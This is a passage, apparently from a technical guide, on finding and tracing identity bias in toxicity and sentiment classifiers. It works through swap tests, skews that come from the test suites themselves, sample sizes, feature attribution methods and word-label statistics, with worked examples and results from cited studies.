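Surana also measured calibration. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. The ordinary model's scores were off by 1.3 percentage points on average over the whole test set, but by 9.6 for comments about gay or lesbian people and 14.4 for comments about Jewish people. Some of this is probably noise, because the measure averages the size of the discrepancy over 15 bands of scores. With only 83 comments about Jewish people, chance alone would produce sizeable discrepancies in many bands.

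### Tests of sentiment classifiers

A sentiment classifier should give "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" the same score. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) tested this with the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 sentences made from eleven templates. They filled the templates with emotion words and either pairs such as "my son" and "my daughter" or first names common among African Americans or European Americans. Fifty teams in a competition ran their systems on the corpus without knowing the sentences' purpose, which produced 219 sets of scores for anger, fear, joy, sadness and overall sentiment.

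For each system, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race, and used a paired t-test to check whether the mean difference was distinguishable from zero. With 438 tests, some would appear significant by chance, so they divided the usual 5% significance level by 438. Depending on the task, 75% to 86% of the systems consistently scored one gender higher. On overall sentiment, 29 of 36 systems gave sentences with European American names more positive scores. The average differences were at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though a single pair differed by as much as 0.34.

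A system can get a non-significant result in this test even if its predictions change with gender. In the anger task, 21 systems consistently scored women higher, with gaps averaging under 0.02. The 12 systems without a significant gender difference had larger gaps on individual pairs, about 0.04, but in both directions, so they cancelled out. The average size of the differences, ignoring their sign, is therefore worth reporting as well as their mean.

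These systems are outdated, but researchers still use the sentences. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes the corpus as a stress test that doesn't represent the population. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) reran the test on newer language models, with mixed results. For sentences with the word "displeasing", the smallest model gave an average intensity of 67 out of 100 when the person was male and 43 when the person was female, while a model with 8 billion parameters gave 28 and 31.

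Kardkovács and colleagues use a language model to write more varied tests. A tester enters a type of bias and the groups. The model lists stereotypes about each group, writes sentences around them and produces a version of each sentence for the other group. Further prompts change the vocabulary, word order and content. The paraphrases exposed biases that the original sentences had missed. Generated tests need checking, however. Between 78% and 93% of the first sentences were positive, so the researchers had to ask for negative ones. In one example, a prompt that was supposed to leave the group unchanged turned "the Asian engineer" into "the Eastern technician".

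Real sentences can also serve as templates. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven language models, in six languages, for the sentiment towards the person named. They left out sentences that a swap would make false, such as one about "US President Donald Trump", and prepared male and female versions of the rest. To measure inconsistency they averaged the entropy of the answers over the sentences:

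inconsistency = (1/m) × Σ H(Yᵢ)

Here m is the number of sentences and H(Yᵢ) is the entropy of the labels that sentence i receives across all the names. The entropy is zero if every name gets the same label, and 0.47 bits if 90% of the names get "negative" and 10% get "neutral". Every combination of model and language was inconsistent to some degree. Entropy measures how much the labels vary but not which politicians get more positive ones, so the researchers also compared average sentiment, which was higher for left-wing and centrist politicians than for those on the right and far right. Replacing the politicians with invented names reduced the inconsistency, which suggests that the models drew on what they had learned about the real people.

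*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, January 2026) was a larger audit that tested 16 models on sentiment and other classification tasks. It used about 1,000 generated templates per task, filled in with the names of politicians, countries and companies. For each template, a name's score was adjusted by subtracting the average over all names and dividing by the standard deviation. Averaged over tasks, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. Because of the division, these figures show which names score higher than others, but a large value can come from a tiny difference in the raw scores if all the names score nearly alike.

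They also compared names' bias scores on templates with their scores on real sentences, and the reported correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. This is good support for using templates to rank names, though a language model had first edited some of the real sentences to remove clues such as gender and place. The correlations could also be high if the biases were twice as large in one kind of text as in the other.

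### Skews that come from the test

Wang and Song took their templates from HateCheck. When they ran the whole suite, one of their four prompted models, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This gap may partly reflect the test suite rather than a skew in the model, because 8 of the 13 false positives about Black people used slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and HateCheck contains such statements only for some groups. Of the 553 templates that name a group, 132 don't cover all seven groups, and 81 of those test reclaimed slurs.

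To avoid this problem, Wang and Song relied on the 421 templates that cover every group, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. For each group they calculated the excess error:

excess error of group g = average over templates of (error for g − mean error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful statement about women and also misses it for one of the other six groups, that template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Under this control, GLM-5.3-Flash's excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. There are only 96 harmless templates, so the remaining skew could be negligible or quite serious. The flags on reclaimed slurs are still errors, and they hurt people who use those words among themselves. But a developer would look for the source of these errors in the training examples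 containing slurs rather than those containing "Black".

Hy4 Preview's miss rate was still 8.3 points higher for hateful statements about women, with an interval from 5.4 to 11.2, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher, with an interval from 2.3 to 6.6. HateCheck reported a similar gap for fine-tuned networks in 2021. Overall accuracy did not reveal the gap, since all four models scored above 95% when Wang and Song averaged their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the templates are not fully independent. Nine of Hy4 Preview's 32 misses about women involved altered spellings, and the model tended to miss a statement together with its respelled versions.

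The prompt can also change the measured skew. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gaps for women fell to 6.7 and 2.6 points, though these changes were small enough to be chance. But the definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 Preview's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A developer who tested only with the definition would have found a skew against immigrants more than twice as large as the one without it.

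Showing a prompted model several versions side by side can also distort the results, because their order may affect its answers and the model may recognize the test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined five models that ranked lists of applicants. Being first on the list moved an applicant by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two could be chance. When applicants differed only in demographic group, the models always declared a tie, and in answer to an open question, they described such lists as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Sending each version in a separate request at least removes the side-by-side comparison that reveals the test.

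*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 replication of the HateBench benchmark, found a skew that is harder to interpret. HateBench tests classifiers on texts that language models wrote about 34 groups. Perspective flagged 595 texts in the "gay" target group, and 508 of these flags were wrong. All but one of the other classifiers had the same problem. In one of the wrongly flagged texts, the speaker was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues suggest that the history of the word "gay" as an insult in online forums may be the cause.

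The original HateBench results contain no such skew. Becker and colleagues had chosen new thresholds, setting each classifier's to maximize its F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of hate speech it catches. They concluded that these thresholds must be responsible for the skew. This is hard to accept for Perspective, because the share of its flags that were right over the whole benchmark hardly changed (77.0%, against 77.4% in the original). One group also has 595 flagged texts, although the replication's design allows for at most 486 new texts about each group and the original benchmark's for 324, so the 595 may include duplicates or texts from another source. Before a developer spends time tracing this skew, somebody should score the same texts at both sets of thresholds and check how those 595 ended up in the group.

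Test labels can introduce their own skew. Becker and colleagues used a language model to label their new texts and checked it against the original human labels. The model's F1 score was 0.96 for texts about Christians but 0.75 for texts about Asian people, and its most common mistake overall was to label harmless texts as hateful. A classifier that correctly labeled such texts about Asian people as harmless would appear to be missing hate speech.

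### How many texts a test needs

Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier flags 10% of harmless comments about gay people and 4% of harmless comments about other groups. The number of harmless comments needed from each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.10 − 0.04)² ≈ 280

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With 100 comments on each side, that chance would be about 39%. Roughly 200 comments about gay people are enough if comments about other groups are practically unlimited. Testing seven groups requires a stricter significance level, and dividing 5% by seven raises the number of comments needed per group from 280 to about 445.

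Few test sets have this many examples for each group. A test set made from a fifth of the Wikipedia data would hold only about 74 of the 370 harmless comments containing "gay". At the word's frequency in this data, a random sample would need about 109,000 harmless comments to include 280 with the word. Searching for the term is far more efficient, although it misses comments that refer to the group in other ways. Identity swaps usually need fewer sentences than the formula suggests, because each sentence is compared with its own swapped version, so differences in difficulty between sentences cancel out.

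When each query costs money, an auditor can also choose the texts more carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for estimating the difference in AUC between two groups from a limited number of queries. The researchers tested it on a toxicity classifier that they had skewed by flipping labels on training comments about Black people, so they knew there was a skew to find.

### From a skew to its source

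All of these tests use only texts, labels and the classifier's outputs. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because platforms often won't give outsiders their model weights or training data. Its audit of a moderation system that handles several kinds of media can identify the stage at which a disparity enters, but not the training examples that caused it.

Guessing the source of a skew from a classifier's scores alone can be misleading, as the results on the Equity Evaluation Corpus show. Kiritchenko and Mohammad trained a simple baseline only on single words in the competition's labelled tweets, with no word vectors or lists of emotional words from elsewhere. It gave slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores to sentences with European American names, and slightly more positive sentiment scores to those with African American names. Most of the competing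 systems did the reverse. Any skew in the tweets was tiny and in the opposite direction on these four tasks, so the likelier sources are the outside resources that the teams added or the way their models combined them.

In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained networks on each of 19 sets of Bengali texts labelled for sentiment, producing 38 classifiers. Of these, 61% gave significantly higher scores to male identities and 24% to female ones. For religion, 61% favoured Muslim identities and 24% Hindu ones. Das and colleagues found no significant relationship between the skews and the backgrounds of the data sets' developers, most of whom were male, Muslim and Bangladeshi. No data set was free of bias, and one that did well on gender often did badly on religion or nationality. With the same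 19 data sets, classifiers built on BanglaBERT, a network made for Bengali, were generally less biased than those built on the multilingual mBERT, so the labelled texts can't account for the whole skew.

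## Finding which words drive a prediction

An identity swap only tests a word that somebody already suspects. A developer who has a few hundred wrongly flagged comments but doesn't suspect any particular word needs to see which words raised each comment's score. Feature attribution methods score each word's contribution to the prediction. The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017 and are still in use, but they measure different things and can score the words in the same comment very differently.

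### One word, three measurements

Take a toy toxicity classifier that only checks whether a comment contains "gay". Its input x is 1 if the word is there and 0 if it isn't:

score = σ(−2.24 + 2.54x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The classifier gives "I am a gay man" a toxicity score of σ(0.30), or 0.574, which matches the toxic share of the 868 Wikipedia comments containing "gay". Without that word, the score drops to σ(−2.24), or 0.096, the base rate of toxic comments.

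Occlusion is the simplest method. A program removes one word, or replaces it with a blank token, and runs the classifier again:

occlusion score of word j = f(x) − f(x without word j)

Here f is the classifier's score. Removing "gay" lowers the score from about 57% to about 10%, so the word's contribution is 0.478. The program runs the classifier once for each word and once for the full comment, so a 30-word comment takes 31 runs.

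Gradient times input is cheaper because it takes a single run forwards and one backwards through the network, whatever the length of the comment. The gradient is the slope of the score, meaning how fast it would change if the input changed very slightly. For the toy model:

gradient × input = x × ∂f/∂x = 1 × 2.54 × 0.574 × 0.426 = 0.62

This is more than the actual change in the score, 0.478. The logistic curve is steepest where the score is 0.5, and 0.574 is close to that point. At x = 0 the slope is only 0.22, but gradient times input applies the steeper slope at 0.574 to the whole change.

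Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the slope over the whole way from a baseline input x′ to the real one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

If the baseline is the comment without "gay", the result is exactly 0.478, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. For longer inputs, the scores of all the words likewise add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. In practice, a program averages the slope at a limited number of points. For the toy model, four steps give 0.525 and 20 steps give 0.488. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5%, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up.

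A real network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the usual baseline sets them all to zero. No actual text produces that input. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

### Two words, and two more methods

If we add an insult with a weight of 5 to the toy model, a comment with neither "gay" nor the insult scores 0.096, one with only "gay" scores 0.574, one with only the insult scores 0.940, and one with both scores 0.995. The insult alone brings the score close to its maximum, so it is no longer obvious how much of the 0.995 is due to "gay".

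Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approach such cases by imitating the classifier with a simpler model that only has to be right about texts similar to the one in question. Their method, LIME, works as follows:

1. Create thousands of variants of the comment by deleting random words.
2. Run the classifier on each variant.
3. Give each variant a weight π that shrinks as it becomes less like the original comment.
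4. Fit a linear model g to the classifier's scores, using at most K words, so that the weighted error Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² is as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the word scores. LIME needs no access to the classifier's internals, so it also works on a commercial service, but running all the variants there costs money. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variants in one example and 15,000 in their experiments.

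SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players. A word's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when words are added to an empty comment one at a time, taken over every possible order. In the toy comment, "gay" raises the score by 0.478 if it comes first and by 0.055 if it comes after the insult, so its Shapley value is 0.27. A comment of 20 words has more than two quintillion orders. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for long inputs in general, and that an approximation called Kernel SHAP combines Shapley values with a linear model like LIME's.

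SHAP normally starts from the classifier's average prediction φ₀, not its prediction for an empty comment, and adds a score φⱼ for each word: f(x) = φ₀ + Σ φⱼ. Kernel SHAP assumes that the inputs are independent of one another (*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, 2022), but the words in a sentence are not.

| Method | "gay" as the only suspect word | "gay" next to the insult | The insult |
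|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Occlusion | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Shapley value | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

(The LIME row gives the full comment a weight of 1, variants with one of the two words 0.5, and the variant with neither 0.1. Other weights would produce other scores.)

The classifier and its weight on "gay" are the same in every cell. Gradient times input gives both words scores near zero because the curve is flat near 0.995, so a slight change in either word barely changes the prediction. Occlusion gives "gay" a low score because the comment would be flagged without it. This correctly shows that the word was not needed, but a developer who relies on occlusion will overlook a biased word whenever another word is enough to trigger the flag. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value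 divide the whole rise from 0.096 to 0.995 between the two words, so "gay" gets a substantial share.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two. They consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

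### From single comments to a list of suspects

One highlighted word in one comment could be a fluke, so the scores from many errors have to be combined. Ribeiro and colleagues arrange them in a table W with a row for each text and a column for each word, and rank the words by:

importance of word j = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

Summing the scores favors words that appear often. Suppose "gay" has a score of 0.48 in each of 5 false positives and "you" has 0.03 in each of 90. Their sums are 2.4 and 2.7, so "you" ranks first. Dividing by the number of occurrences ranks "gay" first, although an average over only a few occurrences is unreliable. For false positives, leaving out negative scores also makes sense, since a word that lowered the classifier's output can't have caused the flag. The same words also need scores in harmless comments that the classifier passed, for the same reason that error counts need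 to be compared with correct predictions.

Someone then has to read the comments behind the list. Ribeiro and colleagues choose which texts to show with a greedy algorithm. At each step, it adds the text whose highlighted words have the most total importance, counting only words not already covered, which reduces repetition. In their experiments, people shown texts chosen this way picked the better of two classifiers more often than people shown random texts.

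The main example in the LIME paper was a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the two subjects. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then marked words for removal over three rounds, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages. The three rounds took about 11 minutes in total for each final classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a similar problem in a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they required. The model treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

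### Do high scores on identity words indicate bias?

These early examples are persuasive, but the researchers picked them. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at scale with 16 variants of attribution methods. They used online comments that mention race, gender or religion, excluding comments containing slurs for these groups. The classifiers were fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa networks and three prompted language models, including Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters.

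For each comment they measured two things:

reliance = attribution score of the identity word with the largest absolute score

individual unfairness = | f(x) − mean of f over the versions of x that name the other groups |

Here f is the probability of the label that the classifier chose. The second quantity comes from swapping the identity group in a comment. If attribution reveals bias, predictions for comments with high reliance should also change most when the group changes. The researchers calculated the correlation between the two quantities separately for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values. The table gives the results for race and the time per comment on one or two high-end graphics processors.

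| Method | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Seconds, BERT | Seconds, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 4.2 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
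| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 1.4 |

Attention is the weight a network gives to each word when it combines them. The network represents a word as a list of numbers, each with its own score, and "mean" and "L2" are two ways of combining those scores into one. The mean lets positive and negative scores cancel out, while the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, ignores signs. The L2 versions did better throughout. Wang and colleagues think the mean versions fail because they have to get the direction of each contribution right. Occlusion worked best for BERT, and the L2 gradient methods worked best for Qwen3-4B. The pattern was similar on a second set of comments and in a small test on tweet sentiment.

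A correlation of 0.32 can be high enough for a useful filter. Among Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race, the half with the higher L2 gradient scores changed by an average of 5.02 percentage points in an identity swap, compared with 0.09 for the other half, so nearly all the sensitivity to race was in the higher-scoring half. Kernel SHAP's correlation of 0.02 is about what noise would produce, because the averaging ignores the sign of each correlation.

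Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it resembles the swap. Occlusion measures how the score changes when the identity word is removed, and the swap measures how it changes when another word replaces it. The two would give different results if a classifier raised the score by the same amount for "black" and "white", because occlusion would show strong reliance and the swap would show none. For words on a prepared list, the swap takes less computation than most of these methods, since it needs only one extra prediction per alternative group. Attribution is more useful for words that nobody listed. Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they measured reliance on only a handful of gendered pronouns but swapped all 222 gendered words on each side, and the correlations barely fell.

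They also checked whether developers could use the usual tests of attribution methods to choose one. These tests delete the highlighted words and measure how much the prediction changes. DecompX, a method that tracks each word's contribution through the layers of a network, did best on them for BERT but had a correlation of only 0.40 with the identity swap. Doing well on deletion tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a method finds bias.

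### Why the scores could not pick the fairest model

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution methods can help a team choose the version of a classifier least affected by identity words. They compared seven versions of each fine-tuned network (one ordinary and six trained to reduce bias) and four prompts for each language model. They used each method to calculate average reliance on identity words in 200 to 500 comments, then checked whether it predicted the order of the versions on a larger test set. No method did so consistently. Performing the swaps on the same small sample worked better, and for the language models it predicted the order exactly.

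The researchers' explanation is that training against bias changes how a model spreads its attribution scores, so a score of 0.2 may not mean the same thing in two versions of the model. In the toy model, gradient times input gave the same weight on "gay" a score of 0.62 in one comment and 0.01 in another, only because the total scores differed. Comparisons within one model average over such differences, but two versions can differ this way on every comment.

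The scores were more useful as a training signal. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for high attribution on identity words:

loss = task loss + α × average reliance on identity words

One such model, BERT trained with integrated gradients, reduced the racial gap in false negative rates from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points, while its accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%. However, in the version selected for its gap in false positive rates, that gap grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points. A penalty like this could also make a model's reliance on the penalized words harder to detect with the method used in training, without removing that reliance. After models were trained against attention scores, attention became much worse at revealing the remaining bias, but occlusion and most of the L2 methods still worked. It is therefore safer to check a repaired model with a different method from the one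 used in its training.

### Asking a language model instead

Prompting a language model to judge whether a prediction was biased is simpler, but it worked poorly when Qwen3-4B judged its own predictions. Wang and colleagues prompted it to check 4,000 of its predictions about race for the influence of stereotypes. The 86 predictions it flagged changed by only 0.065 percentage points on average in a swap, compared with 2.59 for the rest, so it had flagged the wrong comments. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, did better on the same predictions. It flagged 399, which changed by an average of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the others.

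The researchers also asked both judges to name the five words that had most influenced each prediction, and checked whether any were identity words. About half the time, at least one was. Predictions for which Qwen3-4B named an identity word changed by 3.55 points on average, against 1.49 points for the rest, and the larger judge's choices did about as well. These flags were somewhat informative, but the plain gradient method separated the predictions far better with roughly the same number of flags. Both judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, and the larger one was clearly better at the yes-or-no question, so newer models may do better still. Anyone can check this by comparing a judge's flags with the results of identity swaps.

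### Words the methods prefer

A method can pick out the comments where a classifier relies on "black" and still highlight the wrong word in a comment where nobody knows which word the classifier relied on. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (December 2025) looked for this kind of error in *Explanation Bias is a Product*. They fine-tuned BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and assigned the labels at random. The classifiers had nothing to learn and did no better than guessing. Over many sequences, the highest score should therefore have fallen on each position and each kind of token about equally often.

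Position preference is the distance from an even spread across positions, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the maximum). On strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient method scored 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, and with ModernBERT it strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients was much more even, at 0.11 with BERT and 0.16 with ModernBERT, but with ModernBERT it tended to pick full stops over commas. Standard deletion tests gave every method a score near zero, so they did not single out the plain gradient.

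Some of this could come from the classifiers, which may react slightly more to the first token because of their design or their random starting weights. But different methods produced different preferences on the same trained network, so the methods must also contribute. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the practical danger, because Kamp and colleagues recorded only the highest-scoring token, and some token always ranks first, even when all the scores are tiny. On the real task of detecting statements of cause and effect, the classifiers were nearly perfect and most of the preferences were small. BERT's explanations slightly favored the last of three sentences.

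Kamp and colleagues and Wang and colleagues reached seemingly conflicting results about gradients because they made different comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared the score of a known identity word across comments and found that the L2 version of the gradient was among the best detectors of bias. A preference for early positions only adds noise to that comparison. Kamp and colleagues compared the words within one text and found that the plain gradient had the strongest position preference. Listing suspect words also requires comparing words within a text, and there the preference can put the wrong word at the top.

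Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others usually had the strongest preferences. A developer can run two or three methods and be wary of words that only one of them highlights. As a further check, the developer could train a copy of the classifier on shuffled labels, where any word that ranks high reflects the method or the network rather than the task.

### What people see in the highlights

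A person has to decide which of the highlighted words are legitimate clues. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) describes a tool for this, built around an older type of text network with 30 internal features. For each feature, the tool shows a word cloud of the phrases in the training texts that activate it most strongly. People say which category the phrases suggest. The tool then switches off any feature that the classifier uses as evidence for a different category, and retrains the last layer.

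One classifier that had to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies relied on gender. Ten crowd workers judged each word cloud, and their votes switched off about 11 of the 30 features. The equality difference, summed over the two genders, fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. But on a set of abusive tweets, the same procedure made the gender bias worse. Many features responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, and the workers reasonably voted to keep them. The bias fell in most of the tests only after one annotator switched off every feature with gender words, 18 of the 30 on average, and the classifier's F1 score then dropped by 4% on those tweets. Reviewers can recognise an irrelevant word quite easily, but it is much harder to judge a phrase that mixes a real clue with an identity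 term, and abusive text contains many such phrases. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also gets laborious with larger networks such as BERT, which has 768 of these features.

Those workers knew what to look for, because the instructions told them that gender words shouldn't count as evidence. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used images to test whether people would notice a cue that nobody had mentioned. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on the cue. When they knew the cue and chose pictures that contained it, attribution methods highlighted the tag and the stripes but struggled with the blur. The methods also wrongly highlighted the tag for normal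 models that ignored it.

They then asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Faulty models got a median rating of 4 from people who saw no explanations and 3 from people who saw explanations without a warning about possible cues. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median was also 3 among people who saw highlighted pictures and were given a warning. It fell to 2 only with a method that scores a named concept, such as "tag".

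Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier reported a more encouraging result from a study of 27 graduate students and a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Twelve students suspected the snow before seeing explanations, and 25 did afterwards. But the same students answered both times, there was no comparison group, and the explanations included a misclassified husky with the snow highlighted. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the more pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

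An attribution method can highlight only words that appear in the text, so the choice of examples matters when checking a text classifier. A reviewer who reads ordinary comments may never see the problem. Starting from false positives works better because those comments must contain whatever caused the error. However, the cause may not be a word. The network that Dixon and colleagues trained was sensitive to comment length, which word scores can't show.

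Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, note that LIME and SHAP can't score sentiment because it isn't one of the inputs. They instead measured how a toxicity classifier's score changed when they shifted its internal representation of a text towards negative or positive sentiment. In sentences like "They are terrible", negative sentiment raised the toxicity score and positive sentiment didn't. When an identity term replaced "they", some of the classifier's labels became sensitive to neutral and even positive words. A list of single words would show the identity term but not this effect on the words around it.

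Wang and colleagues also ran a small study on text. Six people read 48 comments that BERT or Qwen3-4B had classified correctly, saw the highlighted words, and rated how much the prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with the identity swap at 0.43 when the highlights came from occlusion without signs, 0.34 for occlusion with signs, and 0.12 for the L2 version of gradient times input. With so few comments, the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6, so the ranking is uncertain. The participants found the L2 version easiest to interpret, even though it helped them much less than occlusion did.

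### The same scores from different training data

Occlusion, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients calculate their scores from how a classifier responds to a text. Two classifiers that respond identically to every possible input will therefore get identical attributions under the same settings, even if they were trained differently. One might have learned its weight of 2.54 on "gay" from the 868 Wikipedia comments, while the other might have got that weight from pretrained word vectors and then been trained on perfectly balanced comments. The word would be highlighted with a score of 0.478 in both.

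A highlighted word is evidence of what influenced one model's prediction on one input, relative to a particular baseline. Developers can confirm the word's effect by swapping or deleting it in new comments, but this doesn't show what in the training data caused the effect. For example, "bisexual" was rare in the toxic comments used to train Perspective's first model, so a developer who saw the word highlighted and tried to delete the toxic comments containing it would have found very few.

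## Searching the training data for words tied to a label

Once a developer suspects a word, the next step is to count how often it appears under each label in the training data. Zhang and colleagues published such counts for five identity terms in the full set of 159,686 Wikipedia comments. A program can do the same for every word in a collection and rank the results, which may turn up words that nobody suspected. However, the ranking depends a great deal on the statistic used.

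### Ranking words by their counts

The conditional rate is the share of the comments containing a word w that carry the label:

p(toxic | w) = toxic comments with w / all comments with w

For "gay" this is 498/868, or 57.4%. The rate is easy to understand but unreliable for rare words. A misspelling that occurs only once, in a toxic comment, has a rate of 100% and ranks at the top of the list.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the conditional rate with the base rate:

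PMI = log₂ [ p(w, toxic) / (p(w) × p(toxic)) ] = log₂ [ p(toxic | w) / p(toxic) ]

A PMI of 0 means no link, 1 means the word's toxic share is twice the base rate, and 2 means it is four times the base rate. Since the base rate is the same for every word, PMI ranks words in the same order as the conditional rate and has the same problem with rare ones. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts. The labels in that study were about equally common, but in the Wikipedia data only 9.6% of the added comments should be toxic, or the additions would themselves tie every rare word to toxicity. Adding 100 such comments per word lowers the misspelling's toxic share from 100% to 10.5%, but lowers the share for "gay" only to 52.4%.

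Local mutual information (LMI) gives more weight to common words by multiplying PMI by the share of all texts that contain the word and carry the label:

LMI = p(w, toxic) × log₂ [ p(toxic | w) / p(toxic) ]

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) used local mutual information (LMI) to search claims that people had written for training fact-checking systems. The word pair "did not" ranked highest for refuted claims, and 83% of its occurrences were in such claims. "Yet to" had a higher rate, 90%, but about half the LMI because it was rarer. LMI can also give too much weight to frequency. *AmbiFC* (2021), which used it on another set of claims, reports word pairs that scored high because they were frequent and not because they were strongly tied to a label.

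The odds ratio compares the odds of toxicity with and without the word:

odds ratio = (toxic with w / harmless with w) / (toxic without w / harmless without w)

The odds ratio for "gay" is (498/370) / (14,864/143,954), or 13.0. The odds ratio is useful when toxic comments are scarce and a developer samples extra ones, because the extra sampling raises every word's conditional rate but leaves the odds ratio roughly unchanged.

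Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed ranking words by a z-score:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀ × (1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the word's conditional rate, n is the number of texts containing it, and p₀ is the rate we would expect if the word and the label were not linked. For "gay" the score is (0.574 − 0.096) / √(0.096 × 0.904 / 868), or about 48.

| Word | Comments | Toxic | PMI | LMI (millionths) | Odds ratio | z |
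|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 868 | 57.4% | 2.58 | 8,050 | 13.0 | 47.8 |
| homosexual | 202 | 34.4% | 1.84 | 800 | 4.9 | 12.0 |
| Mexican | 116 | 21.6% | 1.17 | 183 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| blind | 257 | 14.8% | 0.62 | 149 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| black | 1,123 | 13.1% | 0.45 | 413 | 1.4 | 4.0 |

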